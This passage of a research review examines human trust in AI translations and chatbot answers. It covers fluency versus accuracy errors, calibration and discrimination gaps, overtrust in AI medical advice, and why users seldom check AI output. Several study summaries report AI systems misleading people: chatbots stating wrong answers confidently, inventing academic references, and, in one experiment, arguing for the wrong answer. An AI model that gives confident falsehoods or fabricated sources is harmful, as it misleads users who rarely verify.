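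After the clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, but it recovered fully after the next good one. After the misleading translation, trust fell by only 0.21, which was not reliably different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Average trust in the misleading translation itself did not fall even after people read the correct human version. It was 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards.

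The average stayed steady, but the standard deviation of these ratings grew from 1.76 to 2.51, so some readers must have raised their ratings while others lowered them. Martindale and Carpuat suggest that people either care more about fluency than about accuracy or find accuracy harder to judge. They also point out that some participants may never have realised they had been misled, because nobody tested whether they understood the human translation.

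The clumsy translation also had problems besides style. Its accuracy ratings were fairly low, though higher than its fluency ratings, and it was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise attentive readers chose the wrong summary, so they had good reason to trust it less. The third translation, which earlier raters had judged both fluent and accurate, also lowered trust in all three groups, apparently because people found it confusing. Trust in this study may have depended more on whether readers could understand the text than on its grammar.

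This was a pilot study with one example of each kind of error, and participants had nothing to lose by trusting a bad translation. The misleading group had only 28 people, so the 0.21-point fall is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.4. Martindale and Carpuat did not directly test the difference between the clumsy and misleading groups. At the start, 57% of the misleading group already had a positive view of machine translation, compared with 31% of the clumsy group.

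Such prior opinions can also differ between language communities. *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging* (2026) describes Spanish participants as less inclined than Chinese participants to trust ChatGPT's revision of a translation, but the quality of the revisions may also have differed between the two languages.

### Errors that lead to a wrong choice

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, used a task in which translation errors had consequences. At Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they saw a message in Spanish with an English translation, judged the translation and chose which of two pictures showed the place she described. They then learned whether they had chosen correctly.

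The first and last translations were correct. The two in the middle contained one of three types of error, depending on the visitor's group:

- A fluency error made the English odd but did not point to the wrong picture. For example, a string instrument became a "bristle instrument".
- A harmless meaning error read well and was wrong, but still led to the right picture.
- A harmful meaning error read well and led to the wrong picture.

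In one message, the woman had seen several small screens. The Spanish word *chicas* can mean "small" or "girls", and the translation said "There were several girls in glasses." In the harmless version, the correct picture showed a globe with screens displaying women in glasses, so the mistranslation still led to it. In the harmful version, the correct picture showed framed screens, and the wrong one showed an audience watching a film of a girl in glasses.

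The table shows which errors visitors noticed, as measured by whether they rated the faulty translations reliably lower than the correct ones.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed fluency errors | Noticed meaning errors | Chose worse after harmful errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

Knowing some Spanish was not enough to protect people from a fluent mistranslation. Visitors were about equally confident in their choices whichever type of error they saw, so those who followed a harmful error had little sense that something was wrong.

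It is more surprising that visitors with no Spanish missed the fluency errors, since English speakers had spotted them in a preliminary check without knowing Spanish. Xiao and colleagues think people without Spanish relied on the translations because they had no strategy for assessing them, rather than because they were sure they were right. These visitors may also have attributed odd wording to the original text. But only about 21 of them were in each error group, so the study could have missed a modest ability to notice errors. The fluency errors were also smaller than those in Martindale and Carpuat's clumsy passage, typically a single strange word in a short sentence.

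At the end, visitors rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to use the translator again.

| Errors seen | Willingness to reuse |
|---|---|
| Fluency errors | 2.81 |
| Harmful meaning errors | 2.90 |
| Harmless meaning errors | 3.00 |

Xiao and colleagues report that the first two averages are reliably lower than the third, but the differences are only 0.19 and 0.10 points, and each average has a standard error of about 0.2. It is hard to see how differences this small could be reliable unless much of the uncertainty is common to all three groups. One of the four harmless errors was also hardly an error, since "I listened to the babbles of a little baby" is close to the meaning of the Spanish.

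### Do consequences make an error count?

Readers in Martindale and Carpuat's study could see that a translation was wrong, but the mistake had no consequences for them, and on average their trust hardly changed. In Xiao and colleagues' study, visitors were slightly less willing to reuse the translator after a meaning error that made them choose the wrong picture than after one that did not. Two of the four mistranslations were the same in both groups, with only the pictures changed, so the difference is probably due at least partly to the error's consequence rather than its wording. However, visitors who saw harmless errors were also told that they had chosen correctly, which may have made a wrong translation look right.

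The two studies suggest that clumsy wording can reduce trust by itself, whereas a smooth mistranslation does so mainly when it causes a bad result that the reader discovers. The evidence about smooth mistranslations is weak, because the effect was small and the studies measured different things. Feedback had a much larger effect on the students who learned that a chatbot had misled them four times in a row. The museum visitors saw only two errors and learned only that they had chosen the wrong picture, so some may have blamed themselves rather than the translation.

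Visitors who saw harmful errors more often said that they had compared the Spanish with the English. The errors therefore seem to have made people check the translation more closely, but this did not protect those who knew little Spanish.

Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people learn to spot errors when they repeatedly lose points for mistakes. The 45 participants heard 16 short French passages and saw a machine translation of each sentence. They could send any sentence to a "professional" for retranslation before a computer program used the English text to answer a question. A right answer earned up to 12 points, but each retranslation reduced the reward, so retranslating one sentence out of four left nine points. Participants lost six points if they missed an error that made the program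 answer wrongly.

Participants with intermediate or fluent French got better at finding errors as they went along. Those with only basic French hardly improved. The penalties made them more suspicious, so they sent more and more sentences for retranslation, which reduced their rewards.

Participants learned most easily from translations that were unnatural or incomplete, or that came from unclear speech. They found it hardest to learn that the system did worse on sport than on science. So even with penalties, they mostly learned to recognise errors that were visible in the text.

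The groups in this experiment were small, with 13 to 18 people at each level of French. Han and colleagues assigned people to levels partly by how well they judged translations in a separate task, so it is less surprising that the more proficient groups did better. This does not explain why the basic group did not improve with practice.

### When readers can compare the two texts

If people prefer smooth translations because they care little about accuracy, they should still prefer them when they can read the original. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* with 306 people, nearly all of them native English speakers. Participants believed that a system had translated an English text into Chinese and back again. They actually saw either an easy-to-read paraphrase by ChatGPT or a version of that paraphrase that a researcher had revised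 to restore lost content. The original English text appeared beside it.

With simple stories, participants rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale and trusted the system more. With passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, whose sentences averaged 72 words, the two versions' ratings differed by only 0.02 points. Yet the easy paraphrase of the *Meditations* had lost a great deal. Its content words overlapped with the original's by 14%, compared with 45% for the more faithful version.

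The result for the simple stories suggests that readers value accuracy when they can easily check it. With the *Meditations*, they may have failed to notice what was missing, or noticed and found the simpler text just as good. Mao and colleagues asked for only one overall rating, so they cannot tell which. They also tested the two versions in separate periods between 2023 and 2025, and people's expectations of AI may have changed in between.

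Being able to read the original helps a person much less if they can't read the translation. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) asked 72 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to give to a neighbour. They approved 73.3% of the safe translations and rejected 50.9% of the unsafe ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, which is somewhat better than chance, perhaps because many Spanish words resemble English ones.

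### Physicians and discharge instructions

Doctors in American emergency departments face the same decision when they send patients home with written instructions. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 study of Google Translate in which 8% of sentences in Chinese instructions and 2% in Spanish ones contained errors that could cause clinically significant harm.

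Mehandru and colleagues asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give a patient Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from real discharge instructions. Bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the translations inadequate. In one of these, a diagnosis of epilepsy with breakthrough seizures came out roughly as "seizure of seizure". A Chinese patient would probably notice that something was wrong, but a doctor who can't read Chinese can't tell that the translation is clumsy or inaccurate.

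The physicians first judged the sentences without help, then judged them again with one of two aids. Thirty saw a program's estimate of how well the translation kept the meaning. The other 35 saw a backtranslation, the Chinese text translated back into English by machine.

Backtranslation was better at exposing dangerous errors. Of the physicians who saw one, 94% rightly withheld a faulty instruction about two antibiotics, compared with 53% of those who saw the program's estimate. The estimates could be falsely reassuring. Of the nine translations with at least a moderate clinical risk, the program rated two as consistent with the original.

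But physicians with the program's estimate were better at recognising good translations. Their overall score, which gives more weight to confident decisions, rose from 11.2 without help to 19.6, while the backtranslation group's rose only from 7.9 to 8.6. Backtranslation can add mistakes, so the Chinese may be correct even when the English sounds strange.

In the study by Ki and colleagues, backtranslation raised both the share of unsafe translations that people rejected, from 51% to 62%, and the share of safe ones they approved, from about 70% to about 80%. These results may differ from the physicians' because the errors were different. Most of the unsafe Spanish translations contained a deliberate change of meaning, which is likely to show up clearly in the English backtranslation, whereas the physicians had to judge mistakes that Google Translate made on its own.

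## The gap between perceived and actual reliability

Some of the physicians who judged Chinese translations had a program's estimate of each translation's quality. Chatbot users seldom get such an estimate, although a language model computes something similar when it assigns a probability to its answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with people's confidence in the same answers and looked for two gaps. There is a calibration gap if people's confidence matches the model's accuracy less closely than the model's probabilities do, and a discrimination gap if people's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than those probabilities do.

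### How to measure the two gaps

Suppose a model answers five questions and gets three right. The table gives invented figures for the model's confidence in each answer and the confidence of a user who reads that answer.

| Answer | Correct | User's confidence | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | Yes | 85% | 80% |
| 3 | Yes | 70% | 45% |
| 4 | No | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | No | 80% | 30% |

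Steyvers and colleagues measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the difference between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, and average these differences, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

This example calculates ECE with two groups, one for confidence above 50% and one for the rest. All the user's ratings fall into the upper group. They average 84%, but only 60% of the answers are right, so her ECE is 0.24. The model's upper group has two answers, both right, with an average confidence of 85%. Its lower group has three answers, one of them right, with an average confidence of 42%. The model's ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.083 = 0.11, and the calibration gap, the difference between the two ECEs, is 0.13.

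They measure discrimination by the AUC ("area under the curve"), as *EduPanel* did. To calculate it, they pair each right answer with each wrong one and take the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence rating. Three right and two wrong answers make six pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in three of them for the user, an AUC of 0.5, and in five for the model, an AUC of 0.83.

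A user can close one gap without closing the other. If 60% of the answers were correct and she gave each one 60% confidence, her ECE would be zero but her AUC would be 0.5 (ties count as half). ECE also counts underconfidence and overconfidence alike, so a high value does not by itself show that people trust a system too much.

### Judging answers by their default explanations

In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that ranges from high-school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. Participants saw the question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the model's confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence using the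 probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, people | AUC, model | AUC, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, people were more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time. In announcing the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, UC Irvine (2025) emphasises that people consistently overestimated the models' reliability, which fits the multiple-choice results better than the trivia results. With GPT-4o mini, people were almost as well calibrated as the model, but the discrimination gap was the largest of the three.

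The choice of questions may also have widened the calibration gap. The researchers picked questions spread evenly across levels of model confidence, which included many more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a large trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions in the experiment, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. This is less of a problem for the discrimination gap, because AUC depends on how people rank the answers, not how high they rate them.

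Steyvers and colleagues suggest two untested reasons why a model's explanations sound more certain than its probabilities warrant. The first is that models are trained on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. The second is that a model writes its explanation after selecting an answer, so it continues with text that supports that answer even if another option was nearly as probable.

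### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations in nine versions. The researchers had instructed the models to express one of three levels of confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and to write a long explanation, a short one or one without reasons. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, 24 to 34 for short ones and about nine for those without reasons.

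People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word versions, which is not a reliable difference. The answer stayed the same whatever the length of the explanation, unlike in the votes on Chatbot Arena, so the higher confidence came from the extra words.

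The wording also strongly affected participants' confidence, which was lowest for "I am not sure", higher for "I am somewhat sure" and highest for "I am sure". But the instructions to the models sometimes changed the reasoning as well as the wording. When GPT-3.5 had to write a short, unsure explanation of a correct physics answer, it gave a poor reason for doubt and then named a different option as correct. Some participants may therefore have reacted to bad reasons and not only to the hedge. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, and the results were similar.

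Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where it did match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low model confidence.

| Model | ECE, people with matched wording | AUC, people with matched wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.150 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.225 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.111 | 0.689 |

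Both measures improved for all three models. The figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cutoffs between low, medium and high confidence that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.203 and the AUC 0.649, still better than with default explanations. The result is also a simulation, since no participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to the model's confidence.

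Knowing better which of the model's answers were doubtful did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Like the junior residents with doubtful risk estimates, they lacked a better answer. People who rated their knowledge of a topic more highly were no better at judging the model's answers.

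Wording that matches a model's confidence can only be as informative as that confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models also report more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. A chatbot could therefore hedge on correct answers and state wrong ones with confidence.

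### AI answers beside doctors' replies

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked people without medical training to judge answers to real health questions. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "maybe" as an option, and the researchers used these judgments to class 44% of the AI answers as low in accuracy.

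The study had three experiments with about 100 people each. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. They were about as confident when they guessed wrong as when they guessed right. In the second, 96 people rated answers without knowing who had written them.

| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
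|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

Participants trusted the less accurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' replies, and the small differences in favour of the AI could be due to chance. They rated the accurate AI answers reliably higher than the doctors' replies for validity and trustworthiness.

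The doctors' replies were a weak standard of comparison. They were quick posts, and one about taping fingers had several typing errors. Participants rated them 3.97 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 4.48 for the less accurate AI answers. All the answers were short, with averages of 40 to 47 words, so they contained little detail that could expose or obscure an error.

A "low accuracy" label did not always mean an answer was wrong, since three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Six other physicians who didn't know the source rated the AI's and the doctors' answers about equally accurate, while physicians who knew the source rated the AI's lower. The figure of 44% may therefore overstate how many answers were inaccurate and how much trust was misplaced. GPT-3 is also several generations old, and participants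 only imagined being the patient.

In the third experiment, people trusted the accurate AI answers more when the researchers said a doctor had written them. The same label did not reliably change their trust in the less accurate answers.

### Evidence from newer models

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how well people judge DeepSeek R1's answers when they can and can't see the steps it writes out. The participants were high-school graduates, and the problems came from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam, so few could solve them unaided. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. About 25 people saw each kind of explanation.

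| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's steps | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| The steps in full | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

People judged 57% of the bare answers correct when 50% were, so they overestimated the model only slightly. Adding an argument for the answer raised the share judged correct to 66%. People in every group were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, as they were with the older models. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped them do this, but the full steps led to the same share of correct judgements. With about 200 judgements per group, even the difference between 54% and 60% could be due to chance.

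Seeing a model's answer can also raise people's confidence in their own answers more than it raises their accuracy. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people's accuracy rose from 63% to 69% after they saw a model's answer, while their confidence rose from 67% to 78%. When they also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 62% to 70% and confidence from 69% to 85%.

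### Stated distrust and actual reliance

These experiments may seem at odds with how wary people say they are of AI. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a YouGov survey from May 2025 of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Respondents rated AI answers 3.39 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.14 for trustworthiness, both a little above the middle of the scale. In the previous 30 days, 81% said they had received false or inaccurate answers, including 19% who had received them quite often or very often. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise.

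This is lukewarm trust rather than distrust. But the survey turned away 1,586 people who used AI less than once a month, and those who distrust it most are probably among them. A survey of the whole population could therefore find widespread distrust even if regular users relied on AI heavily. Ratings on a five-point scale also cannot show whether people trust AI too much or too little, because no level of accuracy corresponds to a rating of 3.14.

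The same person can also distrust AI and rely on it. If she thinks one answer in ten is wrong, she can accept each answer without contradicting herself, because each one is probably right.

A user may also have nothing better to go on. In one of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students learned after each of four conversations that the chatbot had argued for the wrong answer. They then discussed another question with it. Their confidence in their own answer to that question averaged about 21%, and 61% of them still adopted the chatbot's answer. Afterwards, the students rated the chatbot, on average, 5.6 out of 7 for how often it was incorrect and 2.5 for how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. Among students whose chatbot had always been right, 95% adopted its answer, so distrust reduced reliance. But there were only two answers to choose from, so a student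 who expected the chatbot to be wrong again should have kept her own. Some students may have judged the new argument on its merits and found it convincing.

Students in this study relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when they learned that the chatbot had been wrong. In another of the experiments, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

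In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with more general trust in chatbots reached the right answer more often when the chatbot was right and less often when it was wrong. Medical questions may prompt more caution than the study by Shekar and colleagues suggests. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that participants were sceptical of a chatbot's medical answers regardless of any signs of confidence or sources that came with them.

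### When high trust is justified

As systems become more accurate, users who trust nearly every answer will more often be right to do so. If a system is right 95% of the time and its users believe it is right that often, their trust is well calibrated. When mistakes do little harm, accepting every answer may be the best policy, as it would have been in the experiment by Kim and colleagues if the system had been right 90% of the time.

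A method can also have a high average score without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares ways of deciding which model answers to accept. On its data, 81% of accepted answers are right when every answer is accepted, and 87% are right when another language model judges which to accept. On a combined score that also counts how many right answers each method accepts, the two are almost equal, at 0.89 and 0.90. But the AUC, which measures how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones, is 0.50 for accepting everything, the same as chance, and 0.72 for the judge.

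The difference matters when a user has time to check only some answers. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and she checks the 100 she trusts least. If her AUC is 0.50, she will find about 5 of the errors. At 0.59, roughly what people achieved with default explanations, she will find about 8, and at 0.78, the level of GPT-4o mini's own confidence, about 19. In all three cases, she may correctly believe that the system is right 95% of the time. These estimates assume that her confidence in right answers and in wrong ones follows bell curves of equal width.

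A user who cannot tell which answers are more likely to be wrong can only check all of them or none. If a check takes one minute and a mistake wastes an hour, an unchecked answer loses her three minutes on average at a 5% error rate, so she should check them all. If a mistake wastes ten minutes, the average loss is half a minute, and she should check none. If she had some ability to tell which answers were doubtful, she could check only those and lose less time in both cases.

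Developers cannot solve this simply by having models withhold doubtful answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) finds that models' own confidence, as a predictor of correctness, mostly has an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

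## Why readers seldom check

A user who can't check every answer has to decide which ones are worth the trouble. A check pays when

believed error rate × chance the check finds the error × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose a consultant asks a chatbot for a market figure. A wrong figure would mean 60 minutes of rework. A check takes 3 minutes and has a 0.8 chance of finding an error if there is one. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, each check saves her an average of 0.2 × 0.8 × 60 = 9.6 minutes of rework. But if she believes it is wrong only 3% of the time, she expects a check to save 1.44 minutes, less than the time it takes, so she doesn't check. She would check only if she believed the error rate was above 6.25%.

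If a system is right 80% of the time and a user notices only 15% of its errors, she will think it is right 97% of the time. Her reasoning is sound, but she overestimates the system's reliability because she misses most of its errors.

The chance of finding the error may also be well below 0.8. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a link answered correctly in only 37% of the cases where the system was wrong. If the consultant's checks succeeded at that rate, they would be worthwhile only at error rates above 13.5%.

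*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to AI, in which the effort of checking depends on how thorough the check is. Obvious errors are quick to find, but others require an independent calculation or an expert's opinion. A worker who finds an error also has to redo the task, which reduces the benefit of catching it. The effort and expense of checking also vary by place. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists unreliable internet connections, expensive mobile data, paywalled journals and a shortage of local reference sources.

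### What people say they do

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of a representative sample of 1,503 Americans. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Some said they didn't check because the task was unimportant or because they trusted the system. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Another had checked at first but stopped after using AI for a long time.

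In the same survey, 11% said they checked when an answer looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, as some of the statistics learners did. Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait for suspicion may not check when the only errors are hard to spot.

People seem to check less in experiments than the survey suggests. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants seldom looked at the citations, and in the study by Kim and colleagues, most never opened a link. The survey answers may still be honest, since someone who checks one answer in 20 can truthfully say they check sometimes. Better evidence is scarce. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of people using AI for a task, all of which examine reliance but only six of which examine checking.

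### The loop between trust and checking

If a user counts unchecked answers as correct, the system will seem more reliable the less she checks. Suppose the consultant notices 15% of the chatbot's errors just by reading and checks a random sample of the answers. The table shows what she would conclude if she counted an answer as correct whenever she found no error in it.

| Share of answers checked | Errors found per 100 answers | Expected saving per check | Seems worth 3 minutes? |
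|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.6 | 8.0 minutes | Yes |
| 50% | 9.8 | 4.7 minutes | Yes |
| 20% | 5.7 | 2.7 minutes | No |
| 0% | 3.0 | 1.4 minutes | No |

The chatbot makes 20 errors per 100 answers in every row. The consultant finds enough errors to justify checking if she checks everything, but so few if she checks nothing that checking seems pointless. Either habit can therefore sustain itself, though a busy week could move her from checking everything to checking nothing. Once she checks fewer than about a quarter of the answers, the errors she finds no longer seem to justify the effort, so she checks even less and misses more. She could prevent this decline by calculating the error rate from only the answers she checked, which would average 16.6% however few she checked.

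*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) studied people planning work with several AI agents. Their trust rose from 3.62 out of 7 before the task to 5.54 during it, and they checked intermediate results less often in the second half of the session than early on. This fits the idea that trust and reduced checking reinforce each other, but tiredness or the rush to finish could also explain the drop in checking. The first trust rating also concerned language models in general, while the second concerned the system participants were using.

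The loop can start before a person uses a system. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns that optimistic claims based on benchmarks can lead people to check less or stop altogether. Discovering an error can also reverse the loop. One respondent in the survey by Kelley and colleagues always checked after receiving references that did not exist.

### Sixteen researchers at work

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (2026), Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha watched 16 academic researchers, all PhD students or postdocs, use chatbots for half an hour on their own research tasks. Participants thought aloud and did not know in advance that the study was about checking.

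Participants often checked when something seemed off. In one case, a summary did not sound like the paper's authors, and in another, the chatbot had merged two items from a list in the source. Bold statements without references also made participants suspicious. They could notice most of these clues only if they knew the topic or the source, and those who were new to a topic often did not check at all. One participant said she had never heard of a concept, then accepted it as useful.

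Whether participants checked also depended on how important the information seemed. Six noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. One saw that the chatbot had written "GPT-4" instead of "GPT-4V" but decided that it made no difference to her task. Six participants, including her, put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, thesis or other piece of work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this point "a moment which may never come".

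A single successful check could also make people stop checking. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations before, looked up one of four quotations, found it in the paper and did not check the other three. That check was weaker than it seemed, because the two halves of the quotation came from separate sentences.

Participants followed links, searched for references in Google Scholar, looked up authors and asked the chatbot for better sources. Several of these checks failed.

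| Check | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot for sources | After three requests, one participant had invented references in academic style and the same two links, which were only partly relevant |
| Following links | Some led to a missing page or the wrong one |
| Searching a paper for the chatbot's wording | The search found nothing when the chatbot had rephrased the text |
| Relying on a research tool's label | The tool wrongly called a paper a systematic review, so the participant discarded it |

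One participant took agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini as support for an answer, although two models can make the same mistake. Others assumed that an answer was relevant because it began by restating their question. One of them had asked for papers on storytelling and realized only after rereading the conversation that the chatbot had never suggested any.

The study cannot show how often researchers check. Visani Scozzi and colleagues chose tasks that offered something to check, and thinking aloud may have made participants more careful. The team also notes that it could not see most of the quick decisions not to check.

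### When nobody asks about the check

*When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, March 2026) attributes service workers' failure to check AI-generated content to a lack of accountability, meaning that workers don't expect to have to justify how they checked it. Axios describes the finding slightly differently, saying that workers fail to check mainly because nobody is paying attention to the errors.

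The paper reports six experiments with 1,370 people. In the first, participants imagined working for a marketing agency and approved or rejected four AI-generated posts for a clothing shop. One post wrongly said the shop was open around the clock, and another promised free shipping on every order. Some participants read that they had to check thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, while others read that a basic check was enough and that the posts could go straight to the client.

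People who felt less accountable were more complacent, and complacent people accepted more of the false posts. Each extra point on the complacency scale raised the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 75%. Complacency made no reliable difference for the two correct posts. Le and Kunz found a similar pattern among 160 retail workers who judged an AI summary. The summary included the claim that customers liked the colour options, though no review had mentioned them.

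The evidence that accountability is the cause is weaker than six experiments might suggest. The main analyses appear to use how accountable participants felt, not the instructions they were randomly assigned, and people who feel accountable may be more conscientious anyway. In the first experiment, the two groups also felt similarly accountable, averaging 6.07 and 5.63 out of 7. Participants told that a basic check was enough may have been following instructions rather than neglecting their work.

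In another experiment, an AI report on a refund request left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Feeling unaccountable was most strongly related to complacency when the refund procedure was long and participants also had other urgent tasks. This fits the checking rule, because checking delays the other work.

In their summary for SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, Le and Kunz write that fluent output creates a false sense of security, which leads to complacency. That may be true, but the experiments did not test it, because they varied working conditions rather than fluency.

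Accountability matters under the checking rule because the person who could check an answer may not be the one who suffers from a mistake. Suppose an error wastes 10 minutes of an employee's time and 50 minutes of a customer's. Even if the employee knows that 20% of answers are wrong, checking one saves her only 1.6 minutes on average and takes her 3. If she has to answer for the customer's loss, the check becomes worthwhile.

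In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, a sales and marketing lead said they looked up sources even for output that seemed correct, because they had to be able to defend it. But colleagues can only ask someone to defend AI output if they know that AI was involved. In the University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, researchers report that 61% of employees in their survey of 47 countries had avoided revealing their use of AI.

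### Does a web search help?

In the web search experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people rated false answers lower when they saw search results, but only those who ran the search themselves also rated correct answers higher. The results the researchers supplied were just as good as the ones participants found. The researchers suggest that people are suspicious when a system supplies evidence for its own answer.

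People who searched were more confident in their ratings of correct answers (4.32 out of 5) than people who did not (3.91). For minor hallucinations, the differences in confidence were too small to be reliable, so searching did not clearly make people more certain about subtle errors.

The experiment shows the effect of searching, but not whether people would bother to search. Its questions were also based on common misconceptions that many websites correct, which made searching more likely to help. Searching can do harm when the results are poor. Nahar and colleagues cite Aslett and colleagues (2024), who found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it.

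In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from a language model that was wrong on four of them. They could choose to check its answers by opening links or searching the web. Some participants also saw estimates of how uncertain the model was about each step of its reasoning. They checked outside sources less than participants who saw no estimates, and their answers were not reliably more accurate. They may have used the estimates as a substitute for checking, although the estimates came from the same model as the errors.

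Putting the evidence next to each claim makes checking easier, but it may not be enough to change readers' behavior. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used a tool that did this for answers about research papers. They trusted the language model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but they did not rely on it significantly less, perhaps partly because some had little time to edit the answers.

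### When skipping a check is reasonable

Many unchecked answers are not worth checking. Participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* often verified output that mattered to them professionally or personally, but typically accepted answers to everyday questions. The computer-simulated user in *PA-User* (2026) accepts every answer when nothing is at stake.

Axios notes that double-checking can also use up the time that AI saves. But a user who needs a reliable text can't save that time by skipping the check. If checking takes her longer than writing the text would, she would do better to write it herself.

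The defence works only if errors really are rare and do little harm. The consultant's estimate of a 3% error rate suggests that they are rare, but it leaves out the errors she missed. The average loss can also be low even when a few losses are very large. At an error rate of 1%, a mistake that would waste a week's work, or 40 hours, justifies up to 19 minutes of checking.

The defence also fails when many people will use the same text. If a 3-minute check would save each of 200 students an expected 1.44 minutes, no student has a reason to make it, but a tutor who checks the text once could save them almost five hours in total. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-generated material in a university course, favours such a check before release, particularly in large introductory courses.

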